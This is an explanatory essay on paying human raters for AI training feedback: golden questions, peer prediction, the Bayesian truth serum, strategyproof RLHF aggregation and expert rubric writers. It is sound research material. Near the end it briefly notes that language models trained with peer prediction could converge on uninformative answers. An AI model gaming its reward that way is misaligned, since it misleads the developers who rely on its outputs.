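Everyone in the experiment was offered the bonus, so the results cannot show whether it made anyone more careful. An older paper, *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), varied the bonus on a proofreading task with a base payment of $0.50. Bonuses improved the work only when they were large enough, and beyond that point a larger bonus added little. This may explain why an earlier study found no effect of bonus size, since its smallest bonus was already four times the base payment.

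### How large the bonus has to be

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of control questions should equal the square root of the number of labels. A batch of 400 comparisons would therefore have 20 control questions. Suppose the pass mark is 15 out of 20, and that judging the whole batch carefully costs the rater $40 more in time and effort than guessing.

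A guesser gets each golden question right half the time and passes 2.1% of the time. A careful rater who gets 95% of them right passes 99.97% of the time. Care pays if the extra chance of the bonus is worth at least its cost:

bonus × (0.9997 − 0.0207) ≥ $40

The smallest bonus that satisfies this is about $40.86.

Raters can also be careful on only half the comparisons, which costs $20. They then get 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5% of the golden questions right and pass 51.5% of the time. Moving from guessing to half care is worth the effort once the bonus reaches $20 / (0.515 − 0.021), or about $40.43. Moving from half care to full care requires $20 / (0.9997 − 0.5154), or about $41.30. A bonus of $41.30 therefore seems enough to make full care the best choice, but only because the calculation leaves out the levels of care in between.

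| Share of comparisons judged carefully | Chance of passing | Expected bonus | Cost of care | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | $0.85 | $0 | $0.85 |
| Half | 51.5% | $21.29 | $20 | $1.29 |
| Three-quarters | 90.8% | $37.48 | $30 | $7.48 |
| All | 99.97% | $41.29 | $40 | $1.29 |

The rater does best at about three-quarters care, because the last quarter costs $10 and raises the chance of passing by only nine percentage points. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove more generally that raters reduce their effort until they are only a little above the pass mark.

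The company would have to pay a bonus of about $200 to get the rater up to 90% care by raising the bonus alone. Adding golden questions while keeping the pass mark at 75% lowers care, because luck matters less and the rater needs a smaller safety margin. With 100 golden questions, the rater settles at about 70% care. In theory, adding ever more questions would push care down towards 56%, the level at which a rater gets exactly 75% right. Raising the pass mark is the cheapest remedy. If the company requires 17 out of 20 and keeps the bonus at $41.30, the rater's best choice is about 95% care. The drawback is that fully careful raters would then fail about one batch in 63 through bad luck.

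Paying in proportion to the score removes the temptation to ease off, because each additional bit of care raises expected pay by the same amount. A careful rater gets 95% of the golden questions right and a guesser 50%, so the company would have to offer at least $40 / 0.45, or about $89, for a perfect score. Even a guesser would earn about $44 of that, so the company could recover much of the cost by lowering the base payment.

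All of these figures are for a rater who knows how much effort care takes, the pass mark and the chances of passing. Few raters would do the arithmetic, but many would learn from experience how little care it takes to keep getting the bonus.

### When raters recognise the checks

If the rater in the example could spot all 20 golden questions, careful work on those alone would cost $2 and earn the full bonus, and the other 380 labels would be noise. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* warns that a company with only a small pool of golden questions ends up repeating them, and workers flag them.

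Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a tool to show how easily this could happen. Workers installed a browser plug-in that sent information about their tasks to a shared server. Because the hidden checks came from a limited set, the server could infer which questions were probably checks. The tool still worked when the questions were shuffled or generated by a program. Workers spent more time on the flagged questions but, surprisingly, did not neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work rose. People who relied on such a tool for months to earn a living might behave differently from participants in an experiment.

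*Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) reports on 26 workers who were invited back after behaving suspiciously in earlier tests. Some showed signs of following a system. The researchers advised against golden clips whose file metadata gives away the expected answer. After they redesigned the checks, 38.8% of submissions failed, and those who got through passed a further set of hidden checks 97.5% of the time.

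Redesigning the golden clips changed the study's result. Viewers compared lightly compressed video, which should look the same as the original, on a scale where 0 means no visible difference. The average score was −1.60 with no checks, −1.92 with the original golden clips and −0.09 with the new ones. The original clips did not protect the researchers from bad data here, although a company relying on them would have believed its data was clean.

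### When raters copy an AI assistant

Some labelling platforms now show raters a suggested answer from an AI model, which they can accept or correct. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show that this undermines accuracy bonuses, including those based on golden questions. If the assistant is wrong with probability ε and a rater who makes a given effort catches a share c of its mistakes, the final label is correct with probability

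1 − ε × (1 − c)

When the assistant's error rate ε is 1%, even a rater who catches every mistake raises accuracy only from 99% to 100%. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the payment needed to sustain any fixed level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/ε. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the payment needed grows without limit as the assistant improves. In the worked example, a rater who copies an assistant that is right 95% of the time has the same 99.97% chance of the bonus as a careful rater, with almost no effort.

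Their remedy is for the company to make the assistant give a wrong answer on a small random share of tasks and pay a bonus only to raters who correct it. The reward for effort then depends on how often the company plants errors, regardless of how good the assistant is. In their simplest version, with a risk-neutral rater, the rater's best level of effort equals the share of planted errors times the bonus. If full checking costs the rater 50 cents a task, planting errors in 5% of tasks and paying $10 for each one caught would bring effort to half of full checking. The planted errors must resemble the assistant's natural mistakes, or raters will learn to spot them.

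A company cannot plant errors in an assistant that it does not control, such as a chatbot open in another window. It would have to find questions that such chatbots get wrong, and those may not be representative of the work. The company could also try to detect chatbot use. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific's own researchers found that the platform's checker flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and none of the 124 completed by people. That is a good result against AI systems that fill in a whole survey, but it is little evidence that the checker would catch a person who reads a chatbot's opinion and then clicks on the same answer.

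### When the answer key is wrong or the rater disagrees

Companies may have sound answer keys for some work. Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes hiding "golden questions", which have known answers, among the tasks of people who label recordings from a health hotline in Mozambique. Answer keys for preference comparisons are less certain. Reward models select these golden questions based on agreement with past raters, so a mistake those raters shared can end up in the key. Scale AI, a large data supplier, describes a similar dependence on AI and human judgment in *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale*. Its AI agents check each label against the project's rules, and human experts review the edge cases.

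A few wrong keys do little harm under a lenient pass mark. If two of the 20 keys are wrong, a careful rater still reaches 15 about 99% of the time, though with five wrong keys that falls to 55%. Under the stricter mark of 17, which was the cheapest way to get more care, a careful rater fails one time in five when two keys are wrong. A company that raises the mark therefore needs to check its keys more closely, for instance by reviewing any question that its best raters keep getting "wrong". If the company misses an error, a careful rater can lose the bonus, and on some platforms for professional experts a rater who fails a check can lose more than that.

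Some questions have a majority answer but no correct one. In the Prolific experiment, one of the seven ordinary questions asked whether there were workarounds to avoid paying for copyrighted material. One answer said there were no legal ones. The other listed public-domain works and fair dealing, along with some more doubtful suggestions. A thoughtful person could defend either as the safer answer, because the first is more cautious and the second is in part more accurate, but the study counted only one as right.

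Rules based on agreement can also penalise honest dissenters. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, removed the labels of workers who agreed with the majority less than 25% of the time. The researchers had good reason, since they had found people labelling posts without reading them. Approval ratings had not screened these workers out, because many employers avoid rejecting bad work for fear of hostile reviews. An honest dissenter would rarely fall below 25%, but for later batches the researchers admitted only workers who had matched the majority at least half the time. That rule is harder on someone who reads sarcasm or political hints differently from most people.

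*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to check the reliability of ordinary users, whom a company can't put under contract or test with golden questions. The company shows users answers from two models, one known to be better, and treats a preference for the better model as a sign that a user is reliable. But a user with good reasons to prefer the weaker model's plainer style would count as unreliable.

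Whether dissent is an error depends on what the developer wants from raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes treating them as an extension of the developer, as a source of evidence and as an authority, and finds that people who design these systems seldom say which they mean. If raters are there to apply the developer's standards, departing from the answer key is a mistake, however thoughtful the reason, but if the developer wants to learn what people think, the same answer is information, and docking pay for it teaches raters to hide their views.

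If a careful rater sincerely disagrees with the key on six of the 20 golden questions and answers honestly, they reach the pass mark of 15 only 14% of the time. Giving the answers most people would give raises the chance to 99.97%, which is worth about $35 a batch at a bonus of $41.30. Proportional pay reduces the penalty for honesty to about $24, because each disagreement costs only a small part of the bonus.

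## Rules that make honest ratings the best choice

A company that has no correct answers to check raters against can base their pay on how their ratings compare with one another. Economists have studied such pay rules for more than twenty years. They call a rule incentive compatible if honest reporting is each person's best choice. Most of these rules assume that raters care only about their pay. A company needs different rules for raters who want to influence the finished model, because a small bonus means little to them.

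### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest rule pays two raters when they give the same answer. In a 2004 computer game by von Ahn and Dabbish, two players saw the same picture and scored if their descriptions matched. The game produced many cheap labels, but Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that the game rewards guessing what most people would say. For example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to score by typing "lynx" than "Iberian lynx".

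The same thing happens when raters judge whether an AI model's answers are harmful. Suppose two-thirds of the answers are mild cases, which 10% of raters find harmful, and one-third are serious cases, which 40% find harmful. Raters know these figures but can't tell which kind of answer they are rating. Overall, 20% of their ratings are "harmful".

When a rater finds an answer harmful, the chance that it is a serious case is (1/3 × 40%) / 20%, or two-thirds. The rater therefore expects another rater to find it harmful with probability 2/3 × 40% + 1/3 × 10% = 30%, and acceptable with probability 70%. If a match pays $1, saying "harmful" earns 30 cents on average and saying "acceptable" earns 70 cents. If every rater reasons this way, the company pays the full dollar each time and never learns that any answer is harmful.

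### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed a way round this, called peer prediction. The company uses a rater's report to forecast what another rater will say, and pays the first rater according to how accurate the forecast was. The rater only has to report an opinion, because the company does the calculation.

In the example, a report of "harmful" becomes a forecast that the other rater will say "harmful" with probability 30%. A report of "acceptable" becomes a forecast of 17.5%, by the same reasoning. The company can then use the logarithmic scoring rule:

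score = ln(probability that the forecast gave to what the other rater actually said)

| Report | Score if the other rater says "harmful" | Score if the other rater says "acceptable" | Average score for a rater who found the answer harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" | −1.20 | −0.36 | −0.61 |
| "Acceptable" | −1.74 | −0.19 | −0.66 |

The average in the last column uses the rater's own belief, which is 30% "harmful" and 70% "acceptable". Honesty is the best choice because a logarithmic score is highest on average when the forecast matches the person's belief, and only an honest report produces that forecast. Every score is negative, so the company adds a constant, such as $2, to ensure that raters always receive money. Miller and colleagues give a similar example about product reviews, in which a disappointed reviewer expects most others to be satisfied. In that example, an honest report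 scores −0.69 on average, and pretending to be satisfied scores about −0.75.

Honesty is guaranteed to be a rater's best choice only under two conditions. First, the other rater must be honest too. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. Second, the company must know the figures behind the forecasts, here the 10%, the 40% and the share of serious cases, and raters must believe the same figures. Lehmann considers these assumptions unlikely to hold in most real applications.

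### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes the need for the company to know the figures. It asks each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. The score, with both parts weighted equally, is

score = ln(x / y) + Σ xₖ ln(pₖ / xₖ)

In the first part, x is the share of people who gave the same answer as this person, and y is the geometric mean of the group's predictions of that share (the nth root of the product of n predictions). The second part is a sum over all possible answers k, where pₖ is this person's prediction of the share of people who would give answer k, and xₖ is the actual share. The second part is zero when the prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise.

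The first part rewards answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the group predicted. People who hold an opinion have one more reason than everyone else to think that others share it. In the example, raters who find the answer harmful predict that 30% will say so, while the rest predict 17.5%. The group's average prediction must fall between the two, so a rater who found the answer harmful expects "harmful" to be more common than predicted and "acceptable" to be less common.

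Suppose a large group of honest raters judges one of the serious cases.

| Answer | Share who gave it | Group's average prediction | First part | Second part | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" | 40% | 21.7% | 0.61 | −0.02 | 0.59 |
| "Acceptable" | 60% | 77.3% | −0.25 | −0.14 | −0.39 |

The minority answer scores higher here, but being in the minority is no advantage in itself. On a mild case, where only 10% of raters say "harmful", saying "harmful" loses 0.61 in the first part of the score and saying "acceptable" gains 0.10. A rater who found the answer harmful thinks a serious case is twice as likely as a mild one, so they expect to gain 0.20 on average by saying "harmful" and lose 0.13 by saying "acceptable". The second part of the score is the same either way, because it depends only on the rater's prediction.

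The original truth serum needs many people for the shares to be reliable, whereas peer prediction can work with three. Later versions of the truth serum also work with small groups. The truth serum still assumes that people who share an opinion start from the same beliefs about the world. Lehmann notes that researchers could easily check this assumption against their data, that no study reports having done so, and that some public datasets show people starting from very different beliefs.

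### When raters coordinate

Both rules also have equilibria in which nobody provides any information. If all the raters in the peer prediction example say "acceptable" without reading, each scores −0.19 every time, which is better than the −0.49 that honest raters average. A rater who alone switched to "harmful" would score −0.36, so no rater gains by switching.

Miller and colleagues argued that raters would probably settle on honesty anyway, since they can seldom communicate and many prefer to tell the truth. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested this with nearly 2,000 online workers. Each player secretly received a sweet from one of two kinds of house, which gave out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions. Players told a clown which sweet they had, truthfully or not, and their pay depended on what the others claimed. The same three or four players repeated this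 for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk, but they saw a summary of earlier claims.

| Payment rule | Average pay if everyone is honest | Pay for the easiest way to coordinate | Games that ended in that coordination | Games that ended in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 | about 46% | 5% or fewer |
| Coordinating on either sweet pays the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36%, on gummy bears | under 4% |
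| Players must split three against one to coordinate | $0.90 | $1.50 for three players, $0.90 for the fourth | under 5% | none |
| Coordinating pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

In a fifth version, people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two-thirds of them told the truth throughout. The last two rules in the table stopped players from coordinating, but confused them instead of making them honest. More than half the players under the three-against-one rule answered almost at random.

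The experiment made dishonesty unusually easy by telling players that misreporting was perfectly acceptable. Honest answers also took no effort, so flat pay was at no disadvantage. A rater who has to read two long answers before judging them might well do careless work for a flat fee. Still, raters who judge thousands of answers for the same company have far more than 30 rounds to learn which ratings earn the most.

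Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a better defence in 2013. Their rule pays a rater for agreeing with a peer on the same task and deducts pay for agreeing with the peer's answer to a different task. If everyone always says "acceptable", the bonus and the deduction cancel out and nobody earns anything. In the example, a rater who says "harmful" matches a peer's view of the same answer 30% of the time and of a different answer 20% of the time, for a net gain of 0.10. Saying "acceptable" matches 70% of the time on the same answer and 80% on a different one, for a net loss of 0.10. The rater would have earned more by lying if paid only for agreement, but now earns more by being honest.

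*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Parkes and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to questions with more than two possible answers. It proves that no equilibrium pays more than the honest one, and that raters who don't look at the task earn strictly less.

The proof assumes that raters can base their reports only on their opinions. In preference comparisons, they can also use other features, such as the length of the answers. If all raters pick the longer answer, they agree on every shared pair and on about half of unrelated pairs, for a net score of 0.50. Careful raters whose opinions split 80 to 20 agree on 68% of shared pairs, for a net score of only 0.18. To notice that raters were choosing by length, a company would need information from outside their reports, such as golden questions in which the longer answer is clearly worse.

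### Whether the payments change answers

Another problem with the Bayesian truth serum is that hardly anyone can follow the formula. Prelec suggested simply telling people that honesty will earn them the most. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 mechanisms, calls this the "intimidation method" and notes that most experiments on the truth serum tested this assurance, not the scoring.

The assurance seems to work to some degree. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people giving away real earnings donated 44% of them. People asked only what they would give said 77%, but those who also had the assurance said 47%. Barrage and Lee found a weaker effect when students voted on a donation. With real money at stake, 40% voted in favour, compared with 81% in a hypothetical vote and 66% in a hypothetical vote with the assurance. Gao and colleagues describe a survey in which psychologists who had the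 truth serum admitted to more questionable research practices than those who didn't. But Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic found no effect on answers about people's own health, well-being and language skills, where they perhaps had little reason to lie.

Evidence about the scoring itself is more limited. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people had no assurance but saw their scores as they went along, and over time they claimed to recognise fewer made-up names. Two studies of a related rule, one with students grading each other's work and one with paid online workers, found small improvements in data quality.

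In a larger trial with 1,284 people, Karger and colleagues paid some of them for predicting the forecasts of a group of experts. Their forecasts were about as accurate as those of people paid according to the true outcome, and more accurate than those of people on flat pay. Payment may have helped because forecasting took effort, unlike the task with sweets in Gao's study. But the experts' own pay depended on real outcomes, so they served more as an answer key than as peers.

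The assurance that honesty earns the most is also not quite true. It holds only if everyone else is honest and the mechanism's assumptions are met, and in at least one study honest respondents did not earn the most. Someone who answers a single survey will never find this out, but a rater who is paid every week might. Lehmann concluded that it was too early to advise companies to use these mechanisms, and that simpler ones would be easier to test.

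### Simpler rules for comparisons

Paying raters for agreeing with each other can encourage honest ratings when they compare answers instead of judging each one separately. When raters judge answers separately, "acceptable" is the common verdict, so they can guess it without reading. When they compare two answers, they have no such clue about which one others will prefer until they read them.

In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) study a rule that asks raters to rank several items and scores each rater by the share of pairs that they and a peer put in the same order. If one rater ranks three answers A, B, C and a peer ranks them B, A, C, they agree on two pairs out of three. Chen and colleagues prove that honest ranking is the best choice if the items look alike in advance and every rater is more likely to put two items in the right order than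 in the wrong one. Several standard models of ranking meet these conditions.

Raters comparing AI answers may not expect others to agree with them. Hosking and colleagues found that raters missed most factual errors in confidently worded answers. A rater who finds the mistake in a confident answer and prefers the plainer alternative may expect 70% of others to choose the confident one. Paying for agreement would then penalise the rater who did the most work, as it did in the harmfulness example. Chen and colleagues have tested the rule on simulated data and on a dataset of people's sushi preferences, but have not yet used it to pay anyone.

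Their rule also needs two people to judge the same pair, which doubles the cost for a company that now buys one judgement per pair. *Elicit Comparison*, a set of slides on an earlier rule, shows a way to avoid this. Alice compares an apple with a cherry, Bob compares the apple with an orange, and Chad compares the cherry with the orange. If Alice prefers the apple, the apple is more likely than the cherry to beat the orange. She earns a point if Bob chose the apple and Chad chose the orange, loses a point if Bob chose the orange and Chad chose the cherry, and otherwise gets nothing. A company could do the same with three answers to one prompt.

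Raters who dislike risk may prefer a lie with a safe payoff to an honest answer with a slightly higher average payoff but more risk. Chen and colleagues' rule avoids this because honesty gives a rater at least as good a chance as lying of reaching any given level of pay. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, found that no earlier rule had this property without strong assumptions. A simple fix is to turn each score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, so that every rater wants the highest possible score, however they feel about risk. But pay then depends more on luck and less on the quality of the work.

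### Effort and honesty together

Most of these rules assume that raters have already formed an opinion, while Liu and colleagues' model of golden questions assumes that raters who pay attention report what they think. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, 2025) proposes a model for RLHF in which raters choose both how hard to work and whether to report truthfully.

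The harmfulness example shows why the combination matters. If peer prediction pays $1 per point, a rater who has read an answer and found it harmful gains 4.7 cents by saying so. But a rater who never reads and always says "acceptable" averages −0.502 points, while one who reads and reports honestly averages −0.493, so reading earns less than a cent more. Miller and colleagues prove that a company can always make effort worthwhile by multiplying all the scores by a large enough number. If a rater values the effort of reading an answer at 10 cents, the scores must be multiplied by about 10.7. The pay for a single judgement would then vary by up to $16.60 depending on what one other person said. Comparing each rater with several peers would reduce some of this variation.

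Manyika and colleagues define three properties that a good rule should have:

- Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility concerns the problem in Gao's experiment. Raters should not be able to settle into a pattern of answering without looking.
- ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility is a version of the guarantee behind peer prediction, that a rater who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest too. In similar definitions, a symbol such as ω (omega) marks how far a rule may fall short of the exact guarantee.
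- Effort Competitiveness concerns whether careful work pays better than careless work.

They also propose a rule, Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" has all three. Until they prove it, the model is mainly useful as a list of what a payment rule for RLHF has to achieve.

### Raters who want to steer the model

Some raters may care more about how the model behaves than about a bonus. An activist, for example, might give up a few cents per comparison to make the model favour one side of a dispute. The developer can guard against such raters by changing how it combines the ratings.

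Suppose three raters' ideal levels of bluntness for a model are 2, 4 and 9 on some scale. The developer can set the model to the mean or the median, which is the middle value.

| Reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All honest: 2, 4, 9 | 5 | 4 |
| The rater at 9 reports 21 | 9 | 4 |
| The rater at 2 reports −7 | 2 | 4 |
| The rater at 4 reports 1 | 4 | 2 |

When the result is the mean of the ratings, any one rater can make it exactly their ideal by misreporting if the others are honest. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 10 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The rater whose ideal is 9 can then raise the mean only to 5.33, but the rater whose ideal is 4 can still make it exactly 4 by reporting 1.

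No rater can gain by misreporting when the result is the median. The rater at 9 is already above the median, so a higher report changes nothing, and a report below 4 would pull the result further from 9. Likewise, a lower report from the rater at 2 changes nothing, and a report above 4 would push the result further from 2. The rater at 4 already has their ideal result. Rules like this, which the economist Hervé Moulin studied in 1980, are called strategyproof. The argument applies only when there is a single scale on which everyone prefers results closer to their own ideal.

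### How much harm one rater can do

Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the idea to reward models. They call a training method strategyproof if, for every rater i,

value to i of the model trained on i's honest choices ≥ value to i of the model trained on any false choices by i

and this holds whatever the other raters do. The guarantee is stronger than that of peer prediction, which depends on the others being honest.

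They show that two published methods for learning from people with different preferences fail this test. One trains the model to maximise the raters' average satisfaction. Suppose one rater cares only about detail, another cares only about warmth, and the model has two possible styles. The balanced style scores 0.5 for both detail and warmth, and the dry style scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for warmth.

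| | Balanced style | Dry style |
|---|---|---|
| Detail rater, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Warmth rater, honest | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Detail rater, pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the pretence | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The detail rater gets the dry style by pretending to dislike warmth, which raises their own satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the warmth rater's from 0.5 to zero.

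Raters who compare answers don't give numerical scores, but they can still exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater with a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers chooses the better one 52.5% of the time, and a rater with a gap of 1 chooses it 73% of the time. Buening and colleagues construct a worst case from this. With eleven raters, for example, ten might each prefer style A by a gap of about 0.1, while the eleventh prefers style B by only 0.01. The eleventh claims a gap of about 1 in favour of B, based on a feature nobody really cares about, which is just enough to outweigh the other ten. The model adopts B, and the raters' total satisfaction falls from about 1 to 0.01.

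This works only because the ten honest raters are nearly indifferent and the method lets one person claim a preference as strong as all of theirs combined. Buening and colleagues prove that such harm is possible, but they don't report any rater attempting it. A hired contractor with no stake in the model has little reason to try, though organised users who rate answers for free would have more.

### What strategyproofness costs

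Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any exactly strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible satisfaction. For the 40 contractors that Ouyang and colleagues hired, that would be 2.5%.

The proof relies on a result about elections, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. With three or more possible outcomes, the only voting rules that nobody can manipulate either let one fixed voter decide or always choose between the same two options. If a rule involves chance, it must be a mixture of these kinds of rules to be safe from manipulation. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite style but share a second choice that they like almost as much. Choosing that shared style would satisfy everyone almost completely, for a total of nearly 10. A rule that follows the wishes of one randomly picked rater is strategyproof, but it achieves a total of about 1.

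This is a worst case, and a method can do better when the problem has more structure. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) looks for strategyproof rules that also respect unanimous preferences. It considers both following a randomly chosen rater and voting on each issue separately.

Buening and colleagues' own method is similar. It estimates separate reward weights for each rater, such as one for detail and one for warmth, and then takes the median weight for each feature across raters. Because the estimates are uncertain, it works out a range of plausible medians and chooses the model that does best under the least favourable of them.

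The method also assumes that the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others. In the previous example the model could not become more detailed without losing warmth, so the method's guarantee would not cover that case. When the assumption holds and the weights are known exactly, the method is exactly strategyproof. With real data a rater can still gain a little by misreporting, but the maximum gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons would halve it.

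The gap between the resulting model and the best possible one is at most roughly

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

where d is the number of features, leaving out constants and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour. More raters shrink the first term but increase the second. Halving both terms would take four times as many raters and 64 times as many comparisons from each, or 256 times as many labels in total. This is an upper limit on the gap, so the method may do much better in practice.

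The first term also depends on a questionable step in the proof, which treats the median weight as approaching the average weight as the number of raters grows. This holds if opinions spread evenly around the average. But if 60% of raters slightly dislike emoji, with a weight of −1, and 40% love them, with a weight of +5, the average weight is +1.4 and the median is −1, however many such raters the developer hires. The method would remove the emoji, while maximising average satisfaction would keep them. The median protects against exaggeration by leaving out how strongly people feel, so it also leaves out strong feelings that are honest.

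### Whether developers use these rules

No AI developer is publicly known to pay raters by peer prediction or the Bayesian truth serum, or to combine raters' preferences with a strategyproof rule. The rules that resist coordination are hard to explain to raters, and many of them require several people to judge the same item. The median method needs enough comparisons from each rater to estimate their preferences separately, and its proofs cover only rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. Modern reward models are large neural networks, and Buening and colleagues leave rewards of that kind to future work.

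Researchers have begun to apply peer prediction to AI models instead of people. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses it to evaluate and train language models on tasks too hard for anyone available to mark reliably. Because training rewards models for high scores, they too could settle on uninformative answers.

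## Professionals paid to teach AI their own jobs

However they are paid, ordinary raters lack the expertise to notice that a contract clause is unenforceable or that a diagnosis does not fit the symptoms. AI developers hire professionals for these judgements, usually through data companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Outlier (run by Scale AI). These companies recruit doctors, lawyers, bankers and writers as freelancers and sell their work to developers.

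The business has grown quickly. Mercor told Fortune (2026) in January that it had hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, and said on its website that it paid them about $2 million a day in total. Later in the year, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS, Mercor had more than 100,000 experts in its network and paid them over $4 million a day. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said developers wanted three to four times as much expert work as the company could supply.

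Much of what outsiders know about the work comes from the contractors. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of them for a 2026 feature in The Verge. Most used pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. People with a grievance may be more likely to talk to a reporter, so the interviews are better evidence of what happens on these projects than of how often it happens.

### One task from start to finish

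An applicant first talks on video to an AI interviewer. According to Mercor's *Freelance AI Training Jobs Guide*, the interview takes 20 minutes and gives access to a range of roles. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a former journalist, Katya, then signed a contract, went through a background check and installed monitoring software. She joined a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging app, where hundreds of people were already working.

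For each task, the contractors wrote a request that someone might put to a chatbot, then the ideal answer, then a rubric, which is a detailed list of criteria that define the ideal answer. This took several hours, and other contractors then reviewed the result. On some projects a request counts only if the current model gets it wrong. Contractors call such requests "stumpers".

Suppose a lawyer writes a request from a shop tenant who wants to leave a lease early, and assigns points to four things a good answer should contain. Two models answer the request.

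| Criterion | Points available | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the earliest date on which the tenant can leave | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives the deadline for telling the landlord | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Warns that unpaid rent cancels the right to leave early | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Explains what to do next | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 13 | 11 |

Answer A gets 87% and answer B gets 73%. If the lawyer forgets the criterion about unpaid rent, A gets 82% (9 points out of 11) and B gets 100%. Training on that rubric would favour answers like B, which could lead a real tenant to lose the right to leave, and no one could tell from the marks that a criterion was missing.

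Developers want rubrics because most professional work, such as legal advice or advertising, has no automatic test of quality. Models can learn to code by trial and error on a huge scale because a program can check whether the code runs and gives the right result. Dzieza reports that developers had found that simple preference grading produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. A rubric breaks one overall impression into several narrower questions, which people can often answer even if they could not have written them. Foody argues in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* that AI developers need rubrics more than they need raw text.

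Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing a rubric to designing the bar exam. If a lawyer leaves out a criterion, the omission affects the mark of every answer graded with that rubric.

### Pay and the prospect of replacement

Advertised pay varies by profession, language and country. Dagens PS collected rates from Mercor's listings. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) repeats figures Bloomberg reported in October, and LinkedIn's *Legal AI Trainer, $150-$200/hour* (2026) is a listing from May. The rates for Outlier come from Julián Posada, a Yale researcher who has interviewed data workers for six years. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) is about his November essay.

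| Work | Advertised hourly rate in 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, Mercor | $110 to $250 | Dagens PS |
| Doctors in the US, Outlier | up to $180 | Infobae |
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Senior US attorneys, LinkedIn | $150 to $200 | LinkedIn |
| Lawyers, Mercor | $60 to $150 | Dagens PS |
| Finance experts, Mercor | $60 to $180 | Dagens PS |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | PYMNTS |
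| Software engineers | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Swahili speakers in Tanzania, Outlier | up to $12.50 | Infobae |
| Tagalog speakers in the Philippines, Outlier | up to $7.50 | Infobae |

Mercor says it pays an average of $111 an hour, and its guide puts the estimated average for all AI trainers in the US at $31. Cook's *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour* presents the Philippine rate as pay for the same work American doctors do. But the low rate appears to be for language work, so the gap reflects the profession as well as the country.

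Contractors with high rates may still earn little, because they are not paid while they wait for tasks. The Turkish news site Bianet interviewed a communications expert under the false name Victoria. She had been billing 20 hours a week, but billed only three hours in total over her last two weeks. Even at Mercor's average rate, three hours would bring in only $333.

Unlike ordinary raters, contractors also have a reason to hold back, because good work may help a model replace them. One award-winning documentary maker described the job to a colleague as being handed a shovel and told to dig his own grave. Katie Williams, a video editor who captioned and rated clips for Mercor, joked to friends that she was training AI to take her job, Futurism (2026) reports. A linguist in Dzieza's feature submitted three or four rubrics a week until late 2025, when he could hardly find a question the model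 got wrong. His output fell to about one a week, and the project ended. Five months later, he had found no new work.

The most common reason people give for carrying on is that they need the money. Lindsay, a graphic designer who lost 85% of her work in a year and blames AI for most of it, told Dzieza that she hated the technology but had to pay her rent. Others find the pay good, such as the doctor Arshom Foroutan, who said that Mercor's hourly rate matched a doctor's salary. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) describes workers who are betting that training AI may be the only way to stay relevant. Foody, who runs a company that would profit from this, agrees and expects most jobs in ten years to consist largely of training AI systems.

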